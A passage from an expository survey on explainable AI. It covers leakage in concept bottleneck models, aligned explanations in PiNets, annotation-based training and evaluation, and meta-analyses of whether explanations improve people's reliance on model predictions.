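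The 37.5% isn't a strict limit, because only one person annotated each photograph and an image can show finer differences than a yes or a no. But the usual training labels give every bird of a species the same concepts, even if its tail is out of the picture. A network can therefore recognise the species first and infer the concepts from it, instead of detecting each one in the photograph. The training labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time, so a network with 95% concept accuracy is probably inferring some concepts this way.

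To find out where the extra information came from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the picture each concept score could depend on. They then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the scores:

| What a concept score can depend on | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 72% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 43% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 32% |
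| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 16% |

Most of the extra accuracy disappeared when the view was narrowed, though some of the loss occurred because small patches also make shapes and patterns harder to recognise. Even the 33-pixel network didn't always use the right patch. When it learned from the species-wide labels, it mostly detected body, wing and tail concepts at the bird's head, which is the best guide to the species.

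They also tested a *concept embedding model*, which represents each concept with a list of numbers but shows people only one score for each. Blurring the relevant body part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases but lowered that score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a person watching the scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

### Closing the leak, or living with it

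One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the second part uses it. In the lending example, the applicants with 0.6 and 0.9 would both get a 1, so the network would have to treat them alike. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared yes-or-no designs with graded ones on three image datasets. It measured leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does. The yes-or-no designs leaked almost nothing, while the graded ones leaked on every dataset.

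A low leakage score can be misleading. On the bird photographs, a list of species-wide concepts can identify the species even when every entry is a yes or a no. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives a starker example, a design that has almost no measured leakage because it predicts the answer from the image instead of its concepts. Another test, in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the network. If the network's predictions depend on what the concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance. The paper's own design passed, while one that learns without human concept labels leaked strongly.

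*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) questions whether we should always stop leakage, since concept lists are usually incomplete. For instance, a network limited to a list of animal concepts that leaves out scales will struggle to recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the bird concepts and compared a network without leakage to one with 500 extra, unlabelled units beside the concepts. The network without leakage was 48% accurate and the one with extra units was 73% accurate, while both predicted the concepts about equally well.

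People could still correct the second network despite its extra units, because training penalized it for wrong answers after all the concepts had been set to their true values. Its five largest weights for each species overlapped with those of the network without leakage almost as much as two training runs of the network without leakage overlapped with each other.

This is a good argument for leakage if the aim is accuracy with some human control, but a weaker one if the aim is to justify a prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list of concepts is incomplete, the concepts can't fully explain a network's predictions even without leakage. But if nothing leaks, the second part of the network uses only the listed concepts, so they do account for its predictions, including the wrong ones. With 500 unlabelled units, a doctor or an applicant can't tell from the concepts whether something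 else determined the prediction.

### Coefficients that build the prediction

In a linear model, the explanation produces the prediction. If a lender's score is 2 × income + 1 × postcode, the two terms show what each feature contributed, and their sum is the score. But the coefficients are the same for every input, which is too crude for images, where the same pixel may belong to a cat in one photograph and a wall in another.

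*Self-explaining neural networks*, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018, let the coefficients vary:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

The network learns both the features h and their coefficients θ. Training encourages the coefficients to change slowly, so that the network behaves like a linear model near any one input. But nobody chooses what the features represent. When Koh and colleagues tried to read the ten knee concepts from such a network, the average error was 0.68, the same as for an ordinary network and higher than the 0.53 for a concept bottleneck.

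Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, point out that an ordinary network also ends with a weighted sum of features that it has learned. A self-explaining network keeps those opaque features and adds opaque coefficients. Their *pointwise-interpretable networks*, or PiNets, keep the varying coefficients but apply them to features that people have specified:

ŷ = a + π₁(x)z₁ + π₂(x)z₂ + … + πₙ(x)zₙ

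Here z₁ to zₙ are the specified features, such as the pixels of an image or entries in a table, and a is a constant. An encoder extracts information from the input x, and a decoder turns that information into one coefficient π for each feature. The network then multiplies each coefficient by its feature and adds the results. Lobet and Chiaromonte call the multiplication a "second look" because the data enter the calculation twice, first as x and then as z.

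They say that an explanation is *aligned* if it underlies the prediction instead of rationalising it afterwards, and they set three conditions for this:

- The network itself produces the scores that make up the explanation.
- A simple operation turns these scores directly into the prediction.
- The features that the scores apply to are fully interpretable.

A gradient fails the second condition because the network doesn't use it to calculate the output. Self-explaining networks fail the third condition if nobody can say what their learned features mean. It is debatable whether pixels meet the third condition. People know what a pixel is, but they can't follow a sum of thousands of them term by term, so in practice they have to judge the coefficients as a picture.

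The picture could be nonsense even if the explanation is aligned. Lobet and Chiaromonte therefore propose four criteria, which they illustrate with a photograph of a cat and a litter box:

| Criterion | What it requires | In the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | The explanation picks out the relevant features | It marks the cat and ignores the litter box |
| Aligned | The prediction is built directly from it | The answer "cat" is the sum of the marked pixels' contributions |
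| Robust | It doesn't depend on context | It still marks the cat when the litter box is gone |
| Sufficient | It contains enough to recover the prediction | The network still answers "cat" from the marked pixels alone |

They present all four as criteria of faithfulness, but the first, meaningfulness, measures whether people consider the cause relevant. If a network identified cats by their litter boxes, a faithful explanation would mark the litter box and fail this criterion. It is therefore better to score meaningfulness separately.

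### An experiment with triangles

To test PiNets, Lobet and Chiaromonte generated *ToyShapes*, a set of grey images with up to four squares, triangles and circles. The task was to detect whether an image contained a triangle. Because the researchers had generated the images, they knew where the triangles were and could check the explanations exactly. They trained 30 networks of each design on fresh sets of 1,000 images, with a fifth of each set held out for validation, and kept only networks with at least 98% validation accuracy.

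The *detection score* is the share of triangle pixels that an explanation marks, multiplied by the share of other pixels that it leaves unmarked. An explanation that marks 90% of the triangle pixels and 20% of the rest scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Marking pixels at random with probability p scores about p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

One variant had a simple decoder that wasn't suited to spatial patterns. It classified the images well, but its detection scores were near chance. Its coefficients added up to the prediction, so they were aligned, but they didn't show where the triangles were. The encoder had apparently computed the classification, and the decoder had encoded it in coefficients scattered over the image.

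The other variants had convolutional decoders, which keep track of position. On raw scores, their explanations did better than those of Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method for convolutional networks. Lobet and Chiaromonte then divided each map into marked and unmarked pixels, using the cut-off that gave the best detection score on the test images. After this tuning, PiNets matched Grad-CAM only with additions such as averaging ten networks or penalising explanations that changed when the network received only the marked pixels. However, the tuning requires knowing where the triangles are, and good cut-offs were easier to find for PiNets.

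Direct supervision did best. The researchers gave the network the true triangle pixels for 25 images, about 3% of its training examples, and added a penalty for the distance between its coefficients and the true map:

attribution loss = ‖π̂(x) − π(x)‖

Here π̂ is the network's map and π is the true one. The detection scores were then nearly perfect, and classification accuracy didn't drop. But all the networks found triangles almost without error, so the experiment can't show what happens to accuracy on a hard task.

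A second experiment used satellite images of floods. One network learned from maps that labelled every pixel as water or land, while a PiNet learned only from the number of pixels of each kind. The PiNet's maps were still fairly good, scoring 0.26 for overlap with the true water areas on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for the other network. The maps were sharper than in ToyShapes, possibly because counting pixels requires more precision than saying whether there is any water.

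### Training on reasons that people have marked

People can also mark the *wrong* reasons. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez add a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = prediction error + λ Σₙ Σ_d [A_nd × ∂(Σₖ log p_nk)/∂x_nd]² + a penalty on large weights

A_nd is 1 if a person has marked feature d as irrelevant for example n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how fast the log-probabilities of the possible answers change with that feature. The penalty therefore makes the network less sensitive to small changes in features marked irrelevant.

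In one of their experiments, each image of a handwritten digit had a grey patch in a corner. The patch's shade revealed the digit during training but was random in the test. An ordinary network learned to rely on the patch and did much worse in the test, while penalising reliance on the patch restored most of the accuracy. When nobody has marked any features, the method can also train a series of networks, each penalised for relying on the features the earlier ones used, and an expert can then choose among them.

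Penalising slopes can miss a feature's influence, as the loan network shows. Suppose we mark the postcode as irrelevant and use the slope of h in the penalty. For the applicant (1, 1), the slope for postcode is 1, so the penalty applies. For (1, 0), the weighted sum is exactly 0, where software normally takes the slope of a ReLU to be 0, so there is no penalty, even though a favoured postcode would have helped this applicant. A bank could delete the postcode from its form, but other entries might still reveal it, and the penalty doesn't cover features that nobody has marked. The penalty is more useful for images, where the irrelevant part can't always be cut out.

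Lobet and Chiaromonte's direct supervision is a recent, related method, but it rewards the marked features instead of penalising them, and it acts on the coefficients that build the prediction rather than on a slope.

### Measuring overlap with human annotations

Instead of training on marked features, researchers can use them to check a finished network. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, compare heat maps with the regions that people consider relevant. (Their "alignment" means agreement with people, unlike Lobet and Chiaromonte's.) They average two measures over a whole dataset:

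- *Intersection over union* divides the area that both the heat map and the person mark by the area that either of them marks. It runs from 0 to 1.
- The *pointing game* checks whether the single highest-scoring pixel lies in the person's region.

Two networks were trained on digits with a coloured square in the corner. The square's colour identified the digit in one network's training data and was random in the other's.

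| Network | Accuracy when colour matches digit | Accuracy when colours are random | Top pixel on the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with matching colours | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| Trained with random colours | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% |

The network that relied on a bad reason was more accurate than the other network on the first test. The pointing game revealed that reason without anyone having to suspect the square in advance.

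Which regions count as good is often a matter of opinion. Bang and colleagues trained three networks to recognise smiles, all 92–93% accurate. The top pixel was on the mouth in 84% of cases for one network, in 39% for another and in almost none for the third, which mostly relied on the nose. People can recognise a smile from more than the mouth, so low overlap with the mouth doesn't prove that a network is wrong.

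High overlap doesn't prove that a network has a good reason for its prediction either. A network might identify apples from the right pixels but only by their colour, because every apple in its training data was red. The measures also depend on the heat-map method. Intersection over union ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients across 195 image classifiers, and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM across the 150 of them that contained convolutions.

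Alshami and colleagues had the same difficulty when they measured how much of a concept's heat map fell on the right part of the object. On the birds, the share was 26–40% with Grad-CAM but 53–68% with a variant of it. All three methods they tried gave much lower shares on the two datasets with smaller parts, even though most of the networks predicted those concepts with at least 96% accuracy.

### Do such designs cost accuracy?

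Rudin argued in a 2019 article that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. In Rudin's view, there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, particularly for tables of meaningful features. A dataset often allows many different models of about equal accuracy, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple. People can also find errors in a simple model and its data more easily, which may make the final system more accurate. Rudin's best-known example is a short list of rules, based mainly on age and past offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as a proprietary system used in American courts.

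The evidence for images is mixed. The next table compares ordinary networks with concept bottlenecks. "Graded" is the best result among designs whose graded scores can carry extra information, and "strict" is the best result among designs with yes-or-no concepts or separately trained parts.

| Task | Ordinary | Graded | Strict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee arthritis (error, lower is better) | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 | Koh and colleagues |
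| Birds (accuracy) | 83% | 80% | 76% | Koh and colleagues |
| Birds, another network (accuracy) | 73% | 74% | 73% | Alshami and colleagues |
| Pascal-Part, everyday objects (accuracy) | 89% | 83% | 70% | Alshami and colleagues |
| PartImageNet, objects in 158 classes (accuracy) | 77% | 75% | 10% | Alshami and colleagues |

Knee grading supports Rudin, since using the ten concepts didn't reduce accuracy. PartImageNet is the opposite case, with only 40 concepts for 158 classes. Even a classifier given the true concepts reaches only about 12% accuracy. The graded designs reach 75% with the same 40 concepts, so most of their accuracy must come from information the concepts don't express. The graded design that did best on Pascal-Part got only 77% of the concepts right, and the one that did best on Alshami and colleagues' bird data got 72%.

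*Toward faithful and human-aligned self-explanation of deep models* reports a design that uses interpretable features directly in its decisions and keeps 99.9% of an ordinary network's performance. People judged its explanations good in 89.8% of cases, but this measures how plausible the explanations are, not how faithful.

The standard test can also overstate how much accuracy an interpretable design gives up. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species had one kind of scenery in training and a different kind in the test. The ordinary network got 63% of the test images wrong, and the concept bottlenecks got 48–50% wrong. Many species share each concept, so it appears against many backgrounds, and the scenery is less useful for predicting it. Some of an ordinary network's advantage on familiar images may therefore come from shortcuts that a hospital or a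 bank wouldn't want.

So the claim that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy holds when the available features or concepts are enough for the task. When they aren't, designers can collect better concepts, accept lower accuracy, or let the network use information that isn't in the explanation.

### Readable sums from unreadable coefficients

Even a perfectly aligned explanation can leave out the cause that someone most needs to know about. For inputs of 0 and 1, the loan network's h is simply a × b. A PiNet could calculate the same number as

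ŷ = π₁a + π₂b, with π₁ = b and π₂ = 0.

For the applicant (1, 1), this explanation assigns a contribution of 1 to income and 0 to postcode. The network produced both coefficients, they add up directly to the prediction, and everyone understands the features, so the explanation meets all three conditions of alignment. But the coefficient on income is itself the postcode. With π₁ = 0 and π₂ = a, the network would make the same decisions, but the explanation would attribute them entirely to the postcode.

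Lobet and Chiaromonte's other criteria do rule out the first version. If we keep only what the explanation marks for the applicant (1, 1), the input becomes (1, 0) and the network refuses the loan, so the explanation is not sufficient. But this test doesn't show where the coefficient came from. In a large PiNet, a deep encoder and decoder produce the coefficients, and Lobet and Chiaromonte say that their design moves the black box from the features to the coefficients. To find out why income counted for one applicant and not for another, someone would have to intervene on the inputs or study the hidden units, as with any other network. Concept bottlenecks have the same gap one step earlier, since an ordinary deep network decides whether an X-ray shows a bone spur.

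A fully transparent calculation can also use a bad reason, as the loan network's formula does. A bank could make "lives in a favoured postcode" one of the named concepts in a bottleneck, and the network's explanation would accurately include it. The knee network avoids this problem because its concepts come from the medical standard for grading arthritis. Lending has no such agreed list, so the bank would have to defend each concept it chose.

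## Do explanations give people good grounds for trust?

A bank could justify every concept its lending network uses and still get wrong predictions from it. A loan officer who sees a prediction and its explanation has to decide whether to accept that particular prediction. Researchers often recommend explanations because they increase trust, but more trust is better only if the network is trustworthy.

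### Trust and warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) says that a person trusts a system if they believe it will do some particular thing and accept being vulnerable if it doesn't. Under this definition, there can be trust only where a mistake could have bad consequences. A loan officer who acts on a credit score, for example, accepts the risk that the applicant will default.

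People always trust a system *to do* something, and Jacovi and colleagues call what it is trusted to do a contract. A loan officer might trust a network to predict repayment but not to ignore postcodes. Even trusting a network to be right involves more than its overall accuracy. Suppose a network predicts repayment correctly for 90 of 100 salaried applicants but only 10 of 100 self-employed ones, so its overall accuracy is 50%. If an explanation reveals this pattern, the officer can follow the network's predictions for salaried applicants, reverse them for self-employed ones, and be right 90% of the time.

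A system is trustworthy if it can keep the contract, and trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this with an intervention. Researchers measure people's trust, make the system better or worse, and measure their trust again. If their trust doesn't change, it was unwarranted. The doctor misled by the heat map over the lump might trust the cancer classifier just as much if we replaced it with one that guessed but showed the same heat map. Trust in an accurate system can also be unwarranted, for instance if it comes from a well-designed screen.

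Warranted trust in a system can come from its record in tests or from its reasoning. To trust its reasoning, a person has to understand how the system reached its output and find that this matches their idea of good reasoning. The explanation therefore has to be faithful, and the person has to know what a good reason looks like. Someone without medical training may follow every step of a small decision tree for a diagnosis without knowing whether the steps are sound.

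### What to measure

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system, but a high rating doesn't show that they trust it at the right times. A better measure is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the system's predictions when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Accepting a wrong prediction is *overreliance*, and rejecting a right one is *underreliance*.

Suppose a network answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. The table shows what a person might do with its predictions.

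| What the person sees | Right predictions followed (of 70) | Wrong predictions followed (of 30) | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 56 | 15 | 71 | 71 |
| Prediction and a persuasive explanation | 63 | 22 | 85 | 71 |
| Prediction and an explanation the person can check | 63 | 8 | 71 | 85 |

The persuasive explanation makes the person follow 14 more predictions, seven right and seven wrong, so accuracy stays at 71%. This would probably look like a success on a trust questionnaire. With the explanation they can check, the person still follows 71 predictions, but accuracy rises to 85%.

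A person can also rely on a system sensibly and still get a wrong answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore separates *outcome-graded* reliance, which depends on whether the advice was right, from *strategy-graded* reliance, which depends on whether following it was a sensible policy. Most experiments measure the outcome-graded kind. If a network is right 95% of the time and a person 70%, following the network is a good policy even when its advice is wrong.

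### What the meta-analyses found

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people classified cases. It measured effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People who saw predictions with explanations did much better than people who worked alone (g = 0.52, from 4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who saw predictions without explanations (g = 0.09, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.16, from 7,706 participants). If individual scores typically vary by 10 percentage points, adding explanations to predictions improves the average score by about one point.

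Even that may overstate the effect. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the effect was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.28 in those with the highest risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference, with effects of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, set a higher standard, which is whether people and AI together do better than either alone. Suppose people score 60% alone, 72% with the AI's predictions, and 74% with predictions and explanations, while the AI alone scores 80%. Haag's comparison would show a gain of two points from explanations, but people with AI would still score six points below the AI alone.

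Berger and colleagues reanalysed 74 studies and recorded whether participants learned the right answer after each case. Only ten of the studies gave any participants this feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both, the pair tended to do better (g = 0.30), but the interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). None of the studies varied the feedback experimentally, so some other difference between them may be responsible.

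Feedback plausibly still helps, since it lets people learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes. In lending, however, feedback is slow and incomplete. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies and that clinicians' trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments. But these counts don't account for the size or quality of the studies, and some of the gains may come from the AI's predictions rather than the explanations. In one study, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included SmoothGrad heat maps, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of the heat maps from that of the AI's diagnosis.

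### Experiments with opposite results

Explanations can help in some cases and harm in others even when their average effect is near zero. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found that explanations led people to rely more on a model's predictions without making their judgments more accurate. In the online study, 320 people judged either whether someone in census data earned above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o for each of 20 cases. Three quarters also saw the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

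People who saw neutral explanations followed the predictions significantly more often than people who saw only the predictions. Across all four groups, the type of explanation accounted for about 3% of the otherwise unexplained variation in reliance and less than 1% of that in accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, as with the persuasive explanation in the table. The extremely persuasive style didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. Participants received $5 for taking part, so they apparently lost nothing by making mistakes. The study is therefore a weak test of trust by Jacovi and colleagues' definition, though it still tests reliance.

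Explanations worked better in an experiment with mazes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, showed people a maze with four possible exits and the exit an AI suggested, which was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

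The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which had 50 × 50 squares. The estimated effect was 1.74 (interval 0.89 to 2.76) in the statistical model's units, not percentage points. Writing the path out as "left, up, right" was less effective than highlighting it. In a later exploratory study, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

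The same kind of explanation can also succeed on one task and fail on another. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 100 students work out the missing panels of visual patterns. Students without AI got 24.6% right. Those with AI predictions got 53.5% to 60.5%, and adding explanations, heat maps or probabilities made no significant difference. In a smaller study of 27 students, seeing the prediction raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing an explanation afterwards left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but made the students more confident.

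Cohen and colleagues then gave 80 other students logic questions from the American law school entrance test. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

| Shown with the prediction | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
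| The language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped students follow good advice and correct bad advice, and the students scored higher than the model's own 60%. But they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. Each group had only 20 students, all from technical subjects, and the two tasks used different models, so we can't tell from these experiments why the results differed.

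### Why some explanations help

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve the decisions people make with AI only to the extent that they let people check the AI's answer. They list 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five of them, people given the AI's explanations clearly did better than either people or the AI alone, and in all five the explanation let people check the answer. In three others, people working with the AI also did better than either alone, but they did so even when they saw only its predictions and confidence scores.

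They compare the mazes to problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. Solving a maze may require trying every branch, while checking a path only requires following it. Attribution scores rarely make an answer easier to check in this way. A loan officer who learns that the network relied on income and postcode still doesn't know whether the applicant will repay. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to how well people decide.

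The highlighted path in the maze experiment is a justification, because anyone who follows it to the exit can see that the answer is right, regardless of how the system found it. Vasconcelos and colleagues simulated the AI, so there was no network for the path to describe. Some of the best evidence that explanations help people decide therefore doesn't show that faithful accounts of a network help them.

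But the officer may instead want to know whether the bank's rules allow the decision. The officer can check this immediately if a faithful explanation names the postcode, but an unfaithful explanation could hide a violation. Faithfulness matters whenever people need to judge how the network reached its decision as well as whether the answer is right.

The verification account is also hard to apply in advance. Fok and Weld classed written explanations of logic questions as ones that don't allow checking. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from the same earlier study, but found that explanations from a newer model helped considerably. Unless we can measure how easy an explanation is to check, we may call it checkable only because it helped.

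Vasconcelos and colleagues make the idea easier to test by comparing the effort of solving a task yourself, checking the AI's answer and accepting it unchecked. Checking the path saves little effort in a small maze but a lot in a large one. The reward for being right matters too. When 114 people worked on large mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers for a bonus of 50 cents per correct maze than for one cent. An explanation that works in an experiment may therefore fail in a busy office where reading it takes as long as making the decision.

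Some designers try to make people think by withholding the AI's advice until users have given their own answer. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), in single decisions such measures reduce automatic acceptance more reliably than explanations do. But three such measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that these measures can also make people reject good advice.

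*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 papers, found that expert clinicians may benefit less from AI support than non-experts, though some results were mixed. Expertise should make explanations easier to check, since a radiologist can compare a marked region with what disease looks like, but experts may have less to gain from the predictions. People with technical knowledge can also trust models without good grounds, as data scientists did in an experiment by Kaur and colleagues that Jacovi and colleagues cite.

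Explanations can also persuade people just by looking reasonable. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against documents. Explanations by a language model made them faster but worse at detecting wrong answers, because they relied on the answers more. Passages retrieved from the document were a better compromise for simple questions, and the whole document may have been best for complex ones. Readers can use a passage from the source to check for mistakes that a fluent explanation may only repeat.

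Checking has limits as well. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) describes a system that solves visual puzzles by writing a program for each. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a rule, which the system must apply to a new case. For 106 of 120 puzzles, it found a program that fitted all the examples, but at most 68 of these programs gave the right answer. Running the others on the examples would not have revealed that they were wrong.

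### Predicting the network and finding its faults

Explanations might help people understand a network even if they don't improve individual decisions. One test of this is *simulatability*, how well people can predict the network's output for a new case. Haag's meta-analysis left out experiments of this kind, so its small average doesn't cover them.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple linear model. People who saw the coefficients of a version with only two features were better at predicting the model's estimates, but didn't follow them more closely. Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Marusich and colleagues describe a similar result from Martens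 and colleagues. People understood a model's reasoning much better when they read stories that a language model wrote from SHAP scores than when they saw the raw scores, but the stories didn't change how often they agreed with the model.

Another test is whether people can find a bad cause without being told about it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, deliberately trained a classifier to separate wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong, first without explanations and then with explanations that marked the important parts of each picture.

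| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Students who trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Students who mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The drop in trust was warranted because the classifier was unreliable. But the students had all taken a course in machine learning, and no control group looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Snow is also easy to recognise once a heat map marks it.

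Other faults are harder to see. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on signals they had planted in the images. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective when the user didn't know which signal to look for, especially if it was a signal such as a blurred background. Attribution methods could also suggest that a network relied on a planted signal when it didn't. If a heat map marks the whole background, the reason could be its blur, its colour or what it contains, and the user still has to guess which of these matters and test the guess by changing the image.

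### Who needs the explanation?

These results suggest that explanations may be more useful to developers and auditors than to people making one decision after another. Fok and Weld limit their argument to such decisions and allow that faithful explanations may help with debugging and with judging whether a network will work on new data. An auditor can spend a week examining a lending network, comparing hundreds of explanations and running interventions to test a suspicion. A loan officer with five minutes per application can do little of this. If the auditor finds that the network uses postcodes, the bank can fix it for every later applicant.

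The public can then trust the network because experts have audited it, which Jacovi and colleagues call trust *by proxy*. But applicants still need grounds for believing that the auditors are competent and independent, and that they tested the network on people like the applicants. Audits also examine the network as a whole, so they can easily miss a clerk's mistake in one applicant's record. The applicant is most likely to recognise such a mistake and has the strongest motive to look for it.

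People who want to contest a decision therefore have a good reply to the argument that explanations should go only to specialists. They need grounds for a challenge, such as the postcode in the case of applicant (1, 0), rather than a reason to trust the bank. An explanation that supplies these grounds may give them *warranted distrust*, which is as useful to them as warranted trust is to others.

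The meta-analyses don't measure this benefit, because they measure how accurately people classify cases. To test it, researchers could give people refusal notices, some based on a false record or a forbidden feature, and count how many faulty refusals and how many sound ones people dispute. They would need both counts because a notice that made people dispute every refusal would be no better than an explanation that made an officer accept everything.

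## What would a single objective for explanations have to contain?

Researchers judge refusal notices, heat maps, attribution graphs and concept bottlenecks by different measures, so they often can't say which of two explanations is better. A single objective would put every explanation on one scale, so people could compare explanations and software could search for good ones. Han and colleagues' formula for local imitation partly does this for eight attribution methods, but it doesn't specify which inputs matter or what people find simple.

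The most explicit proposal for explaining a network's inner workings is *compositional interpretability*, from Gauderis and colleagues. They want an explanation to consist of parts that people can describe separately and then combine into an account of the whole. Among sufficiently accurate explanations, they prefer the shortest.

### Counting an explanation in bits

The *description length* of something is the number of bits it takes to state it in a given code. Statisticians use it to choose between theories. They add the bits it takes to state a theory to the bits it takes to correct the theory's mistakes about the data. A theory that is too simple needs many corrections, while one that is too detailed is long itself. Gauderis and colleagues apply this idea with the network's behaviour as the data:

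total = bits to state the explanation + bits to correct it to match the network

Statisticians usually minimise the total, because real data contain noise that no theory should reproduce. A trained network has no such noise, since anyone with the weights can calculate exactly what it does. Gauderis and colleagues therefore keep the two terms apart:

minimise the bits to state the explanation, with its error at most ε

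The person who wants the explanation chooses the error limit ε and how to measure the error, which could be on ordinary inputs only or under interventions as well. The limit applies to every part the explanation describes, so each description must be detailed enough to reconstruct, to within ε, what the part computes. Otherwise, "a mathematical function" would be an acceptable description of anything in the network.

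### When structure pays

The circuit behind the sameness network is an example of how the counting works. It checks whether the inputs in each of two pairs match, then compares the two results. A truth table of the answers takes 16 bits, one for each possible input.

We could instead describe the circuit as a tree of three identical "same?" gates. It takes 4 bits to define the gate, one for its answer to each pair of values. The three gates have six incoming connections between them. Each connection can start at one of the four inputs or at one of the two lower gates, so it takes log₂ 6 bits, or about 2.6, to say where it starts. The total is

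4 + 6 × log₂ 6 ≈ 19.5 bits,

which is more than the table. With eight inputs, the tree has seven gates, 14 connections and 14 possible starting points, and the comparison is reversed:

| Inputs | Truth table | Tree of "same?" gates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 bits | 19.5 bits |
| 8 | 256 bits | 57 bits |
| 16 | 65,536 bits | 151 bits |

Structure pays only when it covers enough cases. If the answers came from coin tosses, no tree would help at any size.

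Corrections also take bits. Suppose a network with eight inputs follows the tree except on 5 of the 256 possible inputs. Each correction takes 8 bits to identify the input and no more, because the tree's yes-or-no answer only has to be reversed. The tree with its exceptions then takes about 97 bits, still far fewer than the table. In this simple code, the table becomes shorter at 25 exceptions.

If we accept an error of 2%, we can leave out the five exceptions and keep the 57-bit explanation. Whether we should leave them out depends on what they are. If the inputs were loan applications, the five could be the people whom the network refused because of their postcode, and an error limit that treats all cases alike would still allow the explanation to omit them.

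The four-input circuit also shows that the shortest explanation may not describe the mechanism. The rival circuit, which pairs the inputs differently, gives the same answers with the same gate and the same number of connections, so it also takes 19.5 bits to describe. The table takes fewer bits than either circuit and contains no mechanism. We can choose correctly only by requiring the explanation to match the network's parts, which the swaps of hidden values tested. When Gauderis and colleagues allow approximation in rewriting a network, they require only that the whole network's outputs stay close to the original's. The rival circuit would pass that test unless the error measure also covered interventions.

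### Simple parts and familiar concepts

A short description can still be hard to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore divide the cost of an explanation as follows:

cost = bits for the wiring + bits for the parts + bits to relate the parts to human concepts

They call the sum of the first two terms the *representation complexity*, which depends only on the network and the code. The last term is the *interpretation complexity*, which depends on the person. The total is an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation in human terms, because anyone who has the description and the translation can derive the explanation from them.

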